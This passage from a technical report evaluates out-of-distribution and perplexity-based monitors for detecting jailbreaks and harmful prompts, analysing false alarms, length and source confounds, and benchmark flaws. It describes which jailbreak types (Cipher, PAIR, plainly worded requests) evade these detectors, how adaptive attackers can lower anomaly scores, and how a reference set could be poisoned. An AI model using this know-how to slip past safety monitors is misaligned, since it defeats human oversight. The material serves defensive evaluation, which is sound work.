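The same combinations can raise many false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. Feng and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 9B monitors on the 500 harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili, with the thresholds still set to flag 1 percent of safe in-distribution conversations. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9 percent, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4 percent.

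The guard's perfect result doesn't show that it understands Swahili. The test contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so a guard that ignored the language would also get zero.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. The false-alarm rate fell from 98.4 to 7.6 percent, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8 percent.

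Even 20 examples among thousands can matter because the covariance matrix is very sensitive to them. Suppose 10,000 reference conversations have a variance of only 0.01 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the average in that direction. Their Mahalanobis distance is 10/√0.01 = 100. Adding 20 of them to the reference set barely moves the average, but it raises the variance to about 0.21, which reduces the distance to about 22.

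### What updating can and cannot repair

This makes updating a good remedy for false alarms on a recognisable kind of harmless input, once someone has noticed the problem and checked some examples. The result may be optimistic for real customers, because the same machine translation process produced both the 20 added conversations and the test conversations. Naturally written Swahili, with slang or mixed languages, might need more examples, and other unfamiliar languages might need their own.

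The update also makes harmful Swahili requests look more familiar. The steady 44.8 percent doesn't rule this out, because MOOD's unsafe conversations test other kinds of unfamiliarity. Before the update, the combined monitor would probably have flagged a harmful Swahili request because of its language alone. Afterwards, detection would depend more on the guard model, which hasn't been tested here on recognising harm in Swahili.

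Updating the reference set can't add kinds of harmless input that nobody has sent yet, so the first users to send each new kind still face false alarms. If the operator automatically adds messages that the detector passes, an attacker could make the format of a planned attack familiar by sending many harmless prompts in that format. People should therefore check additions before they enter the reference set, and the operator should then set the threshold again on separate data.

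### A hypothetical day

Suppose a chat service receives 1,000,000 prompts in a day, of which 0.1 percent are harmful. Its monitor catches 45 percent of harmful prompts, about the average for the Gemma combinations, and flags 1 percent of harmless ones:

| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 450 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 4.3 percent of the alarms are correct. If each of the 10,440 alarms takes a minute to review, the service needs about 22 people working eight-hour shifts. They would find 450 harmful prompts but never see the other 550.

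For half the alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.045 percent. The service would need more than 2,200 held-out prompts for a p-value to get that low. The stricter threshold would also let more harmful prompts through, lowering the catch rate. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports the same effect of rarity in a test where GPT-4.1 judged whether other models' outputs contained hidden manipulation. The share of its alarms that were correct fell sharply when 5 percent of the outputs were manipulative, and harmful prompts here are 50 times rarer than that.

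Now suppose that 1 percent of the harmless prompts are in a language the detector hasn't seen, and that it flags 98.4 percent of them, as in the Swahili test. Those 9,990 prompts produce about 9,830 false alarms. The other 989,010 harmless prompts produce about 9,890, so the total number of false alarms nearly doubles to 19,720, and only 2.2 percent of all alarms are correct.

The guard model alone would catch about 388 harmful prompts at its average catch rate of 38.8 percent. If it flagged none of the prompts in the unfamiliar language, it would raise about 9,890 false alarms. Adding the OOD score would catch 62 more harmful prompts and raise about 9,830 more false alarms, or roughly 160 per additional catch. If adding 20 checked examples reduced the false-alarm rate for that language to 7.6 percent, the OOD score would add about 760 false alarms, or 12 per additional catch.

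## Testing whether the score measures what it claims

An operator can set a threshold correctly on a score that measures the wrong thing. If the attacks in the test data are longer than the ordinary prompts, a score that mostly tracks length gets a good AUROC, and its conformal p-values are still valid. Six checks catch the most common failures of this sort:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
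| 1. Decide in advance whether a high score means OOD | A backward score that someone flips after seeing the labels |
| 2. Match the lengths of the ID and OOD texts | A score that mostly counts tokens |
| 3. Match their source and format | A score that recognises which collection a text came from |
| 4. Include harmless but unfamiliar prompts | A novelty score that passes for a harm score |
| 5. Keep a final test set untouched | Settings that suit the test data by luck |
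| 6. Report intervals | Differences that chance could explain |

Saghir's study, which condenses a text's path through a language model into nine features, is a good worked example. Saghir posted it in April 2026, then posted a heavily revised version in October that changed some of the main claims.

### Fixing the direction in advance

A distance detector scores texts as more anomalous the further they are from the reference set, but harmful texts don't have to be further away. In the October version, Saghir gave the same nine features to two methods and tested both on held-out hate-speech data, matched for length. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples got an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance score, fitted only to ordinary tweets, got 0.444. The features therefore carry some information about which tweets are hateful, but the distance score tends to rank hateful tweets as less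 anomalous than ordinary ones.

Flipping the distance score would require labelled examples and give 0.556, still well below the classifier. The classifier can learn the direction in which hateful tweets differ from ordinary ones, whereas the distance score counts departures in every direction equally.

The same contrast appeared on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots. Saghir then froze the method and tested it on two new datasets. The distance score got 0.467 on Civil Comments and 0.435 on tweets labelled for irony. Irony is harmless, so the reversal isn't limited to toxic text. The main pattern also held when Saghir changed the feature selection and the underlying model. But it isn't universal, because a set of cached evaluations that Saghir also examined showed no reversal.

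Perplexity has a similar problem. In the April version, jailbreaks had an average perplexity of 42, compared with 28 for the ordinary prompts in the same task. Prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants to hijack a model, averaged 256, compared with 464 for their ordinary counterparts. Both differences were modest compared with the variation within each group, but a rule that flags high perplexity would tend to rank jailbreaks above ordinary prompts, as it should, and wrongly rank injections below them.

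### Why a separable group can look familiar

The reversal has a simple geometric cause. Let μ be the average of the reference vectors and μ_G the average of some group of test texts. For a text z from that group,

z − μ = (z − μ_G) + (μ_G − μ)

Take the squared length of both sides and average over the group. The cross term disappears because z − μ_G averages to zero, which leaves

average of ‖z − μ‖² = ‖μ_G − μ‖² + average of ‖z − μ_G‖²

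The first term on the right is the squared distance between the group's centre and the reference centre, and the second is the group's spread around its own centre. The same identity holds for Mahalanobis distance once the coordinates are rescaled.

Suppose an ID group has a displacement of 0 and a spread of 4, so its mean squared distance is 4. An OOD group has a displacement of 1 and a spread of 1, so its mean is 1 + 1 = 2. The OOD group looks more familiar on average, even though its centre is farther away. Saghir found this pattern in the reversed contrasts, where the anomalous groups had more distant centres but tighter spread. This seems plausible for tweets, since ordinary ones can be about anything and hateful ones probably cover fewer themes.

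The AUROC depends on the order of individual pairs, so the means alone don't determine it. If both groups in the example are normally distributed along a single dimension, the AUROC is about 0.41, so the ranking is backwards. But suppose the ID group has squared distances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, and every OOD text has a squared distance of 2. The means are still 4 and 2, yet the OOD text scores higher in four pairs out of five, for an AUROC of 0.8. The one extreme ID text raises the ID mean without affecting most of the pairs. A researcher therefore has to measure the ranking directly.

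To test whether spread affects the ranking, Saghir kept the groups' centres fixed and equalised their spread. This changed the rankings, improving results on some tasks and worsening them on others. In the one-dimensional example, raising the OOD group's spread from 1 to 4 increases the AUROC from 0.41 to 0.54. If an OOD group started with a spread of 9, reducing it to 4 would instead make its texts look more familiar. Equalising the spread requires labels for each text's group, so it can diagnose the problem but can't be built into a detector that has only normal examples.

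### Matching length

The April version gives the average lengths, in tokens, for four tasks:

| Task | ID texts | OOD texts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 103 | 331 |
| ToxicChat | 32 | 83 |
| Text-message spam | 21 | 51 |
| Hate speech | 27 | 28 |

With length gaps this large, counting tokens is already a strong detector. It had an AUROC of 0.874 on jailbreaks and 0.919 on spam without using a language model. In the October version, Saghir adapted D²HScore, a method designed to detect made-up answers, to score inputs. The adapted score also got 0.919 on the spam development data, but after length matching it fell to 0.530, barely better than chance.

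Scores based on attention are especially exposed to this problem. A token at position t can attend to t tokens, counting itself, so the entropy of its attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is at most log t. Averaged over a text of T tokens, the maximum is

(1/T) Σ_t log t ≈ log T − 1

for long texts. The exact value is 3.64 nats for 100 tokens and 5.91 for 1,000. A long text can therefore reach an average entropy that no short text can, whatever either one is about.

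The researcher can match lengths by sorting the texts into bins by length and sampling the same number of ID and OOD texts from each bin. Suppose 80 of 100 ID texts are short and 20 are long, while 20 of 100 OOD texts are short and 80 are long. A score based only on whether a text is short or long has an AUROC of 0.80. After sampling 20 ID and 20 OOD texts from each bin, the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. The April version used ten bins and also statistically adjusted some of its scores for any remaining length differences.

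Matching lengths discards 120 of the 200 texts in the example above, and the matched AUROC doesn't cover very long jailbreaks that have no ordinary counterpart. If real attacks are longer, length is a legitimate clue, but an operator can easily count tokens without the score, and an attacker can often write a shorter prompt. Matching shows what the score adds to a token count.

A score from a trained guard model can have the same flaw. In the April version, the ranking performance of confidence scores from WildGuard, an open guard model, fell from 0.80 to 0.54 after matching. Saghir notes that this result doesn't evaluate the model's yes-or-no decisions.

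*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) limits guardrail training data to prompts of fewer than 100 characters, to match typical user queries, and treats prompts transformed by jailbreak techniques as OOD. Such transformations often add a lot of text, so it would help to know how well token count alone does on the same test.

### Matching source and format

Matching the lengths of ordinary texts and attacks doesn't help much if the ordinary texts are emails and the attacks are role-play scripts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much detectors can rely on such differences. The study trained linear classifiers on language models' internal vectors, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead tests the classifier on each dataset in turn, after training it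 on all the others.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising any of those eleven datasets is enough to label its prompts correctly.

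Fomin still found an average gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts. A classifier can apparently learn differences between the two classes in one dataset that don't hold in others.

To find the responsible features, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w_j, with its weight when dataset i is left out, w_j^(−i). The retention of the feature is

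r_j = min_i [ w_j^(−i) / w_j ]

If a feature's weight is 2.0 and never falls below 1.9 when any one dataset is left out, retention is 0.95 and the feature is probably useful on new data. If leaving out one dataset changes the weight from 2.0 to −0.4, retention is −0.2, so the feature's meaning depended on that dataset. By this measure, 28 to 44 percent of the most important features were shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap.

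Unlike these classifiers, an OOD score isn't trained on labelled attacks, but it has a similar weakness. Its reference set comes from particular sources, so text from any other source can look unfamiliar. The best protection is to take both halves of the test from one source, as the ToxicChat task does. A single published collection may combine several sources, so the origin of its texts still needs checking. For the three MOOD test sets with unusual answers, Feng and colleagues drew the prompts from the same distribution as the training data, so their origin can't reveal the label.

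If matching isn't possible, the researcher can at least hold out an entire dataset of harmless prompts. A detector fitted to two instruction datasets should accept most prompts from a third. If it flags those prompts about as often as the harmful ones, it is probably detecting the change of source.

### Including harmless novelty

A detector can pass the first three checks and still respond to any kind of novelty. For example, it might rank harmful prompts above ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but do no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) at ranking them above harmless prompts in an unfamiliar language. Testing it only against ordinary prompts would not show that its score fails to separate harmful prompts from unfamiliar harmless ones.

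In the April version of Saghir's study, a distance score using MiniLM, a small text encoder, had an AUROC of 0.83 on a change of topic between newsgroups and 0.48 on jailbreaks. These figures are from before length matching, but they show that a detector can detect a harmless new topic quite well and still be useless for detecting attacks.

The test set should include several kinds of harmless novelty, such as new topics, new languages and pasted code, with a false-alarm rate reported separately for each. The combined monitor that flagged 98.4 percent of harmless Swahili conversations would have shown a much lower false-alarm rate if those 500 conversations had been mixed into a much larger collection of harmless English ones.

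### Keeping a final test set untouched

Developers try many layers, features and settings, and some will do well by luck. Suppose a researcher tests 20 scores that carry no information, each on an independent sample of 200 ID and 200 OOD texts. The best of the 20 will have an AUROC of about 0.55 on average, but only about 0.50 on a fresh test set.

The distance score in Saghir's April version was fitted only to normal texts, but labelled OOD examples influenced which features it used. The selection process started with 21 features and repeatedly removed one if doing so improved the detection AUROC or hardly changed it, leaving nine. Calculating that AUROC requires labelled OOD examples, so the score depends on labels even if the selection used only development data.

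The Civil Comments and irony tests in the October version are stronger evidence because the method was fixed before the tests were run. An operator can do the same by setting aside some attack types and some kinds of harmless novelty, writing down every setting, and running the test once. If a disappointing result leads to a change in the detector, the next version needs a new test set.

### Reporting intervals

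With n ID and n OOD texts, the 95 percent interval around an AUROC near 0.5 extends about 0.8/√n in each direction. This is ±0.08 for 100 texts of each kind and ±0.036 for 500. It therefore takes about 590 texts of each kind to distinguish an AUROC of 0.467 from 0.5, and about 150 to distinguish 0.435.

Length matching removes texts, which widens the intervals. The April version began with 200 texts per class and had an effective sample size of 118 to 364. If the smallest sample had 59 texts of each kind, its interval near chance would be about ±0.10, which is wider than many differences between published methods.

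The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. If 500 jailbreaks come from 20 templates, they contain much less information than 500 written separately. In that case, the researcher should calculate the interval by resampling whole templates, keeping all the variants of each template together.

### How the study's claims changed

The April version had a different title, *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs: A Two-Pathway Framework*, and reached more optimistic conclusions about the distance score:

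| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of length | Several attention-based scores fall to about chance after matching | Still a main finding, with D²HScore on spam as the example |
| Distance score on hate speech | 0.605 | 0.444 |
| Distance score on ToxicChat | 0.580 | Backwards |
| Main explanation | Different parts of the model process different kinds of OOD text | Groups differ in both centre and spread |
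| Main advice | Match lengths | Also check how the chosen score ranks texts |

The "two pathways" were the two parts of each layer, attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Saghir proposed that attacks mainly disturb attention, while changes of content mainly disturb the MLPs. To test this in the April version, Saghir copied one part's output from the model's run on a normal text into its run on an OOD text and measured how far the OOD text's path moved. Copying the attention output had 1.61 times the effect of copying the MLP output for jailbreaks, and 0.78 times for hate speech. Both differences were statistically significant, but those for ToxicChat and spam were not.

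Other evidence for the framework was mixed. In a layer-by-layer comparison on hate speech, attention dominated in 68 percent of layers in the main model, Qwen3-0.6B, but only 19 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. Neither the title nor the abstract of the October version mentions pathways.

The distance score also showed signs of instability in April. Its main results were 0.605 on hate speech and 0.850 on jailbreaks, but a separate test of the model's components gave 0.484 and 0.651 for the full set of features. Some encoder-based distances were also strongly reversed. BGE-large, a text encoder, had an AUROC of 0.10 on jailbreaks before length matching. Saghir treated such results as failures to separate the groups, but an AUROC of 0.10 means that the encoder separated them well but ranked them in the wrong order.

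The revision kept the April version's warning about length, which is the part of that version a reader can rely on most. It dropped the claim that a distance over these features gives a weak but correct ranking of hateful and toxic text.

### Instruction datasets against harm benchmarks

Many tests of unfamiliarity as a safety signal take their "safe" prompts from instruction datasets and their "OOD" prompts from separate collections of harmful text, as Ganguly and colleagues do with T3. This design can easily pass the first check, because researchers can fix the score's direction in advance, and it can pass the second if they match the prompts for length. But it always fails the third, because each collection supplies only safe prompts or only OOD prompts, so a prompt's source reveals its label.

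In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined the same design using probes trained to detect harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84 to 100 percent accurate, and above 95 percent on most pairs of datasets, so counting words is usually enough to score well on this test.

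They then trained probes to tell Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, from ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful ones, and tested them on other collections. Dolly is another set of ordinary instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of each that the probe flagged as harmful:

| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
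| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

On six of the seven models, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Probes trained on a different harmful dataset, BeaverTailsEval, did better but still flagged only 10.5 to 30.5 percent of the HarmBench prompts. Sentence form seems to explain part of this failure. Probes also flagged most harmless rewrites that kept the form of a harmful prompt, and paraphrasing those rewrites restored much of the lost accuracy.

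An OOD score wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. It doesn't learn what one harmful collection looks like, so it might flag HarmBench and AdvBench because they differ from Alpaca. But it might flag Dolly for the same reason. A high AUROC on the usual design shows that the score can separate those harmful collections from those instructions, which is useful to an operator whose normal traffic resembles the instructions and whose attackers write like the benchmarks. But a high AUROC doesn't show that the score responds to harm, or how many false alarms it would raise on harmless prompts from elsewhere.

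Researchers can make such a result much more informative by reporting token-count and word-count baselines, holding out one whole instruction dataset, and testing harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful ones. Each addition can rule out a particular shortcut, but none shows that the score detects harm. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), for example, improves probes by adding an instruction to classify the prompt. The gain remains even when that instruction contains no attack vocabulary, which rules out trigger words in the instruction as the cause. The paper still claims only that the classification format gives a signal that transfers better between its benchmarks, not that its probe detects harmfulness.

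## When harmful prompts look familiar

A score that passes all six checks can still be a poor defence, because it detects harmful prompts only to the extent that they are unfamiliar. Ganguly and colleagues make the fullest case that harmful prompts are unfamiliar.

### The case that attacks must be unusual

Guard models learn from labelled examples of harm. An attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the examples leave out, while developers have to keep adding new ones. Ganguly and colleagues propose modelling safe prompts instead, so that nobody has to list the attacks. Their argument has four steps:

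1. Safe prompts vary a lot on the surface but occupy a fairly small region of a model's representation space.
2. An adversarial prompt has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a weakness in the model.
3. This departure shows in the prompt's representation.
4. A detector fitted only to safe prompts can therefore catch attacks of a kind that nobody has seen.

On this basis they call jailbreaks out-of-distribution "by definition". *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also describes jailbreaks as essentially out-of-distribution, but only as a hypothesis about why models answer them less confidently.

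Ganguly and colleagues found evidence that safe prompts are concentrated by measuring how far the vectors of 10,000 Alpaca instructions lie from their average. The distances closely matched those expected for a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions. If every coordinate of such a Gaussian has a variance of 1, about 90 percent of points lie between 30.8 and 33.2 units from the centre. This range is narrow because the squared distance is a sum of 1,024 terms whose random variations largely cancel out.

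Samples from a Gaussian in many dimensions generally lie in a thin shell like this one. The safe prompts lie in this shell, but harmful prompts with a similar average and spread would too.

The claim that attacks must depart from ordinary language is weaker. Some models have so little safety training that attackers don't need to disguise their requests. In Rubenbauer and colleagues' test, for example, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly worded harmful requests.

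Even a well-trained model can fail on ordinary language. Chen and colleagues use an older division of jailbreaks into two types. The first type sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The second uses kinds of input that safety training didn't cover. Only the second type has to be unfamiliar, and only relative to the safety training, so the same input could be quite common in an operator's traffic.

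Unfamiliarity helps detect some jailbreaks. When Feng and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to a guard model, the share of jailbreaks it caught in their test rose from 46 to 65 percent. That gain depends on how unfamiliar those particular jailbreaks were, and a prompt can be an attack without being unfamiliar.

### Plainly worded requests

Ganguly and colleagues tested their detector, T3, and several older scores on six collections of harmful prompts. The safe prompts came from their usual mix of instruction datasets. These are the AUROCs, with the guard model PolyGuard for comparison:

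| Harmful prompts | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

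Mahalanobis distance does worse than chance at separating harmful prompts from safe ones on five of the six datasets. On MaliciousInstruct, a randomly chosen harmful request looks more familiar than a randomly chosen safe prompt about 78 percent of the time. The same score did better than chance on toxic comments, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.73.

The form of the text probably explains much of the difference. Tweets and online comments don't look like instructions, but AdvBench contains 520 short requests, many of them commands to write, create or explain something. Instruction datasets are full of such commands. The safe prompts are also more varied, and a tightly clustered group can look familiar even if its centre is some distance from the reference average.

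Using several averages instead of one doesn't solve the problem. A Gaussian mixture with eight clusters, fitted directly to the text vectors, had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on MaliciousInstruct, almost the same as Mahalanobis distance.

One older score, fDBD, did much better on MaliciousInstruct, at 0.85. It relies on an extra classifier that Ganguly and colleagues trained to tell the safe texts from synthetic background data. But it reached only 0.57 on AdvBench and 0.35 on RealToxicityPrompts, so an operator would have had little way to know in advance when to trust it.

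T3 does far better than the plain distances. It has a higher AUROC than PolyGuard on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but a lower one on the other four collections. Its results on XSTest are particularly weak, even though this version of the test is fairly easy because its safe prompts came from the instruction mix rather than from XSTest's own set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### What T3's false-positive figures seem to measure

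Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when it catches 95 percent of harmful ones, but their published figures don't fit this definition.

The over-refusal test on OR-Bench used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and the reported FPR95 for T3 with the Gaussian mixture is 22.17 percent. That figure matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The figures for AdvBench also match whole numbers out of 520, the number of harmful requests it contains.

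The figures therefore appear to give the share of harmful prompts that a detector missed when it accepted 95 percent of safe ones, which is the convention Hofmann and colleagues use. The 22 percent on OR-Bench would then be the share of toxic prompts that T3 let through while flagging 5 percent of safe ones, not an over-refusal rate. The FPR95 figures for toxic comments presumably need the same correction.

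On this reading, T3 with the Gaussian mixture missed 16 percent of the requests in AdvBench and between 54 and 81 percent in each of the other five collections. Mahalanobis distance missed 519 of the 520 AdvBench requests. A public service would need a false-alarm rate well below 5 percent, which would cause it to miss more harmful requests.

### Disguised requests and overlapping data

Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on 46 harmful requests from HILL, a project that reworded such requests to resemble innocent study questions. They fitted T3 to 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly and used another 250 for testing. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and a reported FPR95 of 4.35 percent, which corresponds to 2 of the 46 attacks. They take this as evidence that a harmful request can't easily pass as a safe one.

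The result is encouraging but comes from only 46 prompts. T3 missed 2 of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 percent. The test also included no genuine study questions written in the same style. If one method reworded all the attacks, T3 may have detected the style of the rewording, and it might flag a real chemistry student's question for the same reason.

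A similar doubt applies to T3's near-perfect AUROCs on requests that break rules about code (0.996) and human resources (0.998). The harmful requests come from narrow fields, whereas the safe prompts are general instructions, so T3 could separate them by topic.

The test on WildGuardMix, a collection with labels for both harm and adversarial style, has a further problem. Ganguly and colleagues count a prompt as harmful if it has either label, so flagging a harmless prompt in an adversarial style counts as a success. The safe half again comes from their own instruction mix. T3's AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90 therefore show that it can detect prompts that are harmful or adversarial in style, but not that it can tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones, as a safety filter must.

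Neither T3 nor any other method in the comparison could separate the answers that human raters preferred from the ones they rejected in Anthropic's hh-rlhf conversations. All the AUROCs were around 0.5, no better than chance, and the two kinds of answer had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The test is somewhat unfair, since a rejected answer may only be the less helpful of two harmless ones.

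Ganguly and colleagues blame the toxic material in the preferred answers, and conclude that OOD methods fail when safe and harmful content overlap. This seems statistically right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that attacks are OOD by definition, because if the two can overlap, some harmful prompts are in-distribution. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 to screen for unusual prompts and sending borderline cases to a slower system that can reason about intent.

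### Perplexity by type of jailbreak

Perplexity measures predictability instead of distance, so it could in principle catch attacks that distances miss. Chen and colleagues tested it on several types of jailbreak, most of them built from AdvBench requests. The harmless prompts came from conversations with GPT-4, reasoning problems and language-understanding exercises. The AUROCs differ between the two versions of Llama 2 because many of the attacks were tailored to the model:

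| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| MAC (automated, unreadable) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GCG (automated, unreadable) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| AutoDAN (automated, readable) | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Handwritten, outside safety training | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten, conflicting aims | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| PAIR (automated, readable) | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Cipher (encoded) | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Perplexity detects the unreadable attacks very well. On the smaller model, the threshold that Chen and colleagues report caught 97.6 percent of GCG attacks and flagged 6.2 percent of harmless prompts. These attacks fit the argument from novelty best, because an automated search produces text that no ordinary person would write, and a language model assigns that text high perplexity.

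The Cipher result is the reverse. These prompts had lower perplexity than harmless prompts in about 99 percent of pairs on the smaller model and 98 percent on the larger one, even though a person would probably call them the strangest in the table. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the prompts' fixed format, which makes them easy to predict.

GCG and Cipher lie at opposite extremes of perplexity, so a typicality test that flags both very high and very low values might catch both attacks. It would help less with attacks whose perplexity is ordinary. Some of the handwritten jailbreaks may be like this, but the two handwritten rows combine 28 different attacks, so an AUROC of 0.53 could also come from mixing attacks that perplexity ranks correctly with attacks it ranks backwards.

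AUROC also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that theirs had fairly high perplexity, which left the score "essentially performing reverse detection" on well-written attacks. A bank whose customers send short, predictable questions could get quite different AUROCs for the same jailbreaks. The table therefore shows how much the type of attack matters, but the bank couldn't use it to predict its own results.

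### Confidence in the first token

Chen and colleagues' own detector measures how confidently the model begins its answer, not how predictable the prompt is. Its score is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer, and a low probability suggests a jailbreak.

On Llama 2 7B, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.89 for AutoDAN and 0.96 for Cipher, so it detected the encoded prompts that perplexity ranked as less suspicious than harmless ones. But on Vicuna 13B the figures were 0.05 and 0.30, because that model's confidence at the start of its answers was higher for these jailbreaks than for harmless prompts.

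The full method, FJD, also puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt, which tends to raise confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. It then divides the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities.

Changing the temperature can change which of two prompts gets the more confident answer. Chen and colleagues give an example with three possible tokens. At a temperature of 1, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 0.73, and logits of 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The second top probability falls more because that answer has two moderately likely alternatives instead of one.

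With both steps, the AUROCs for AutoDAN and Cipher rose to 0.96 and 0.99 on Llama 2 7B, and to 0.94 and 0.89 on Vicuna 13B. Most of the improvement on Vicuna came from correcting the score's direction. However, the researchers chose the temperature using training data that included jailbreaks, so an operator with only normal prompts couldn't set up the detector the same way.

These tests also compare jailbreaks with ordinary prompts from other sources. They don't show what happens when a harmless prompt uses role-play or a harmful request is plainly worded. Rubenbauer and colleagues' results suggest that plainly worded harmful requests are hard to detect, since their models began answering them about as confidently as ordinary ones.

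Attackers who know how a detector works can also lower their prompts' anomaly scores. When Chen and colleagues tested this with full access to the model, FJD's AUROC on Vicuna 7B fell to 0.48.

### Uncertainty inside the model

The signal might be clearer before the model reaches its answer. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), Nikolenko and colleagues measure how uncertain a model is at each token of the prompt, using its middle layers. They apply the logit lens, a technique that converts the vectors from a middle layer directly into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The uncertainty at position t is the entropy of those probabilities:

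H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely, and zero when the model is certain of the next one. Unlike surprisal, it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

Average entropy was a poor indicator of whether a prompt was a jailbreak, but the trend in entropy from the start of the prompt to the end was much more informative. Suppose a prompt of four tokens has entropies of 3.0, 2.6, 2.7 and 2.1. The average is 2.6, and the entropy falls in five of the six pairs of an earlier and a later token. The same values in reverse order have the same average, but the entropy falls in only one pair. A rank-based score, such as this count, captures that difference.

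The signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded by the last one, so a detector that reads only the model's output would miss much of it.

The main tests paired harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT with harmless prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak. The trend consistently separated harmful from harmless prompts on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models without a trained classifier. But for harmful prompts, it tended to be downward on Llama and Qwen and upward on Gemma. Each AUROC uses the direction that suits the model, and an operator would need labelled examples to find that direction.

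The researchers also report results from a layer about 69 percent of the way through each model, because that depth did best on average. They call their analysis of depth exploratory, which is fair because they used the same tests to choose the layer and to evaluate it.

### Matched benign prompts

How well the entropy trend identified harmful prompts depended heavily on which harmless prompts they were compared with. The trend separated harmful prompts from WildJailbreak's benign prompts more easily than from the everyday conversations in UltraChat, even though WildJailbreak is a collection about jailbreaks.

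Nikolenko and colleagues report that separation between harmful and harmless requests fell significantly on JailbreakBench, where both cover the same broad topics. They call these harmless requests the "genuinely hard negative". The trend therefore seems to depend partly on topic or wording, not just on harm.

A researcher can't tell by looking which harmless prompts will be difficult for a given score, so it is safer to test several kinds and to include pairs that differ only in whether the purpose is harmful. For a household assistant, one pair might be "How do I read my own deleted messages?" and "How do I read my wife's deleted messages?"

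Scores trained on harm labels can fail here too. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that their harm probes flagged most harmless rewrites that kept the form of a harmful prompt. A familiarity score tends to produce the opposite error on such pairs, letting the harmful prompt through because it resembles the harmless one.

T3 has no published result on matched pairs of this kind. Its AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86 on JailbreakBench measures how well it separates the harmful prompts from general instructions, and would probably be lower if JailbreakBench's own harmless requests replaced those instructions.

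### What safe examples leave out

A familiarity score ranks prompts by how rare they are among safe prompts. The best score, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is the ratio of a prompt's probability among harmful prompts to its probability among safe ones. A reference set of safe prompts gives only the probability among safe prompts.

Suppose a detector can see only the form of a prompt, and the forms have these invented frequencies:

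| Form | Safe prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmful divided by safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Role-play | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Garbled | 1% | 10% | 10 |

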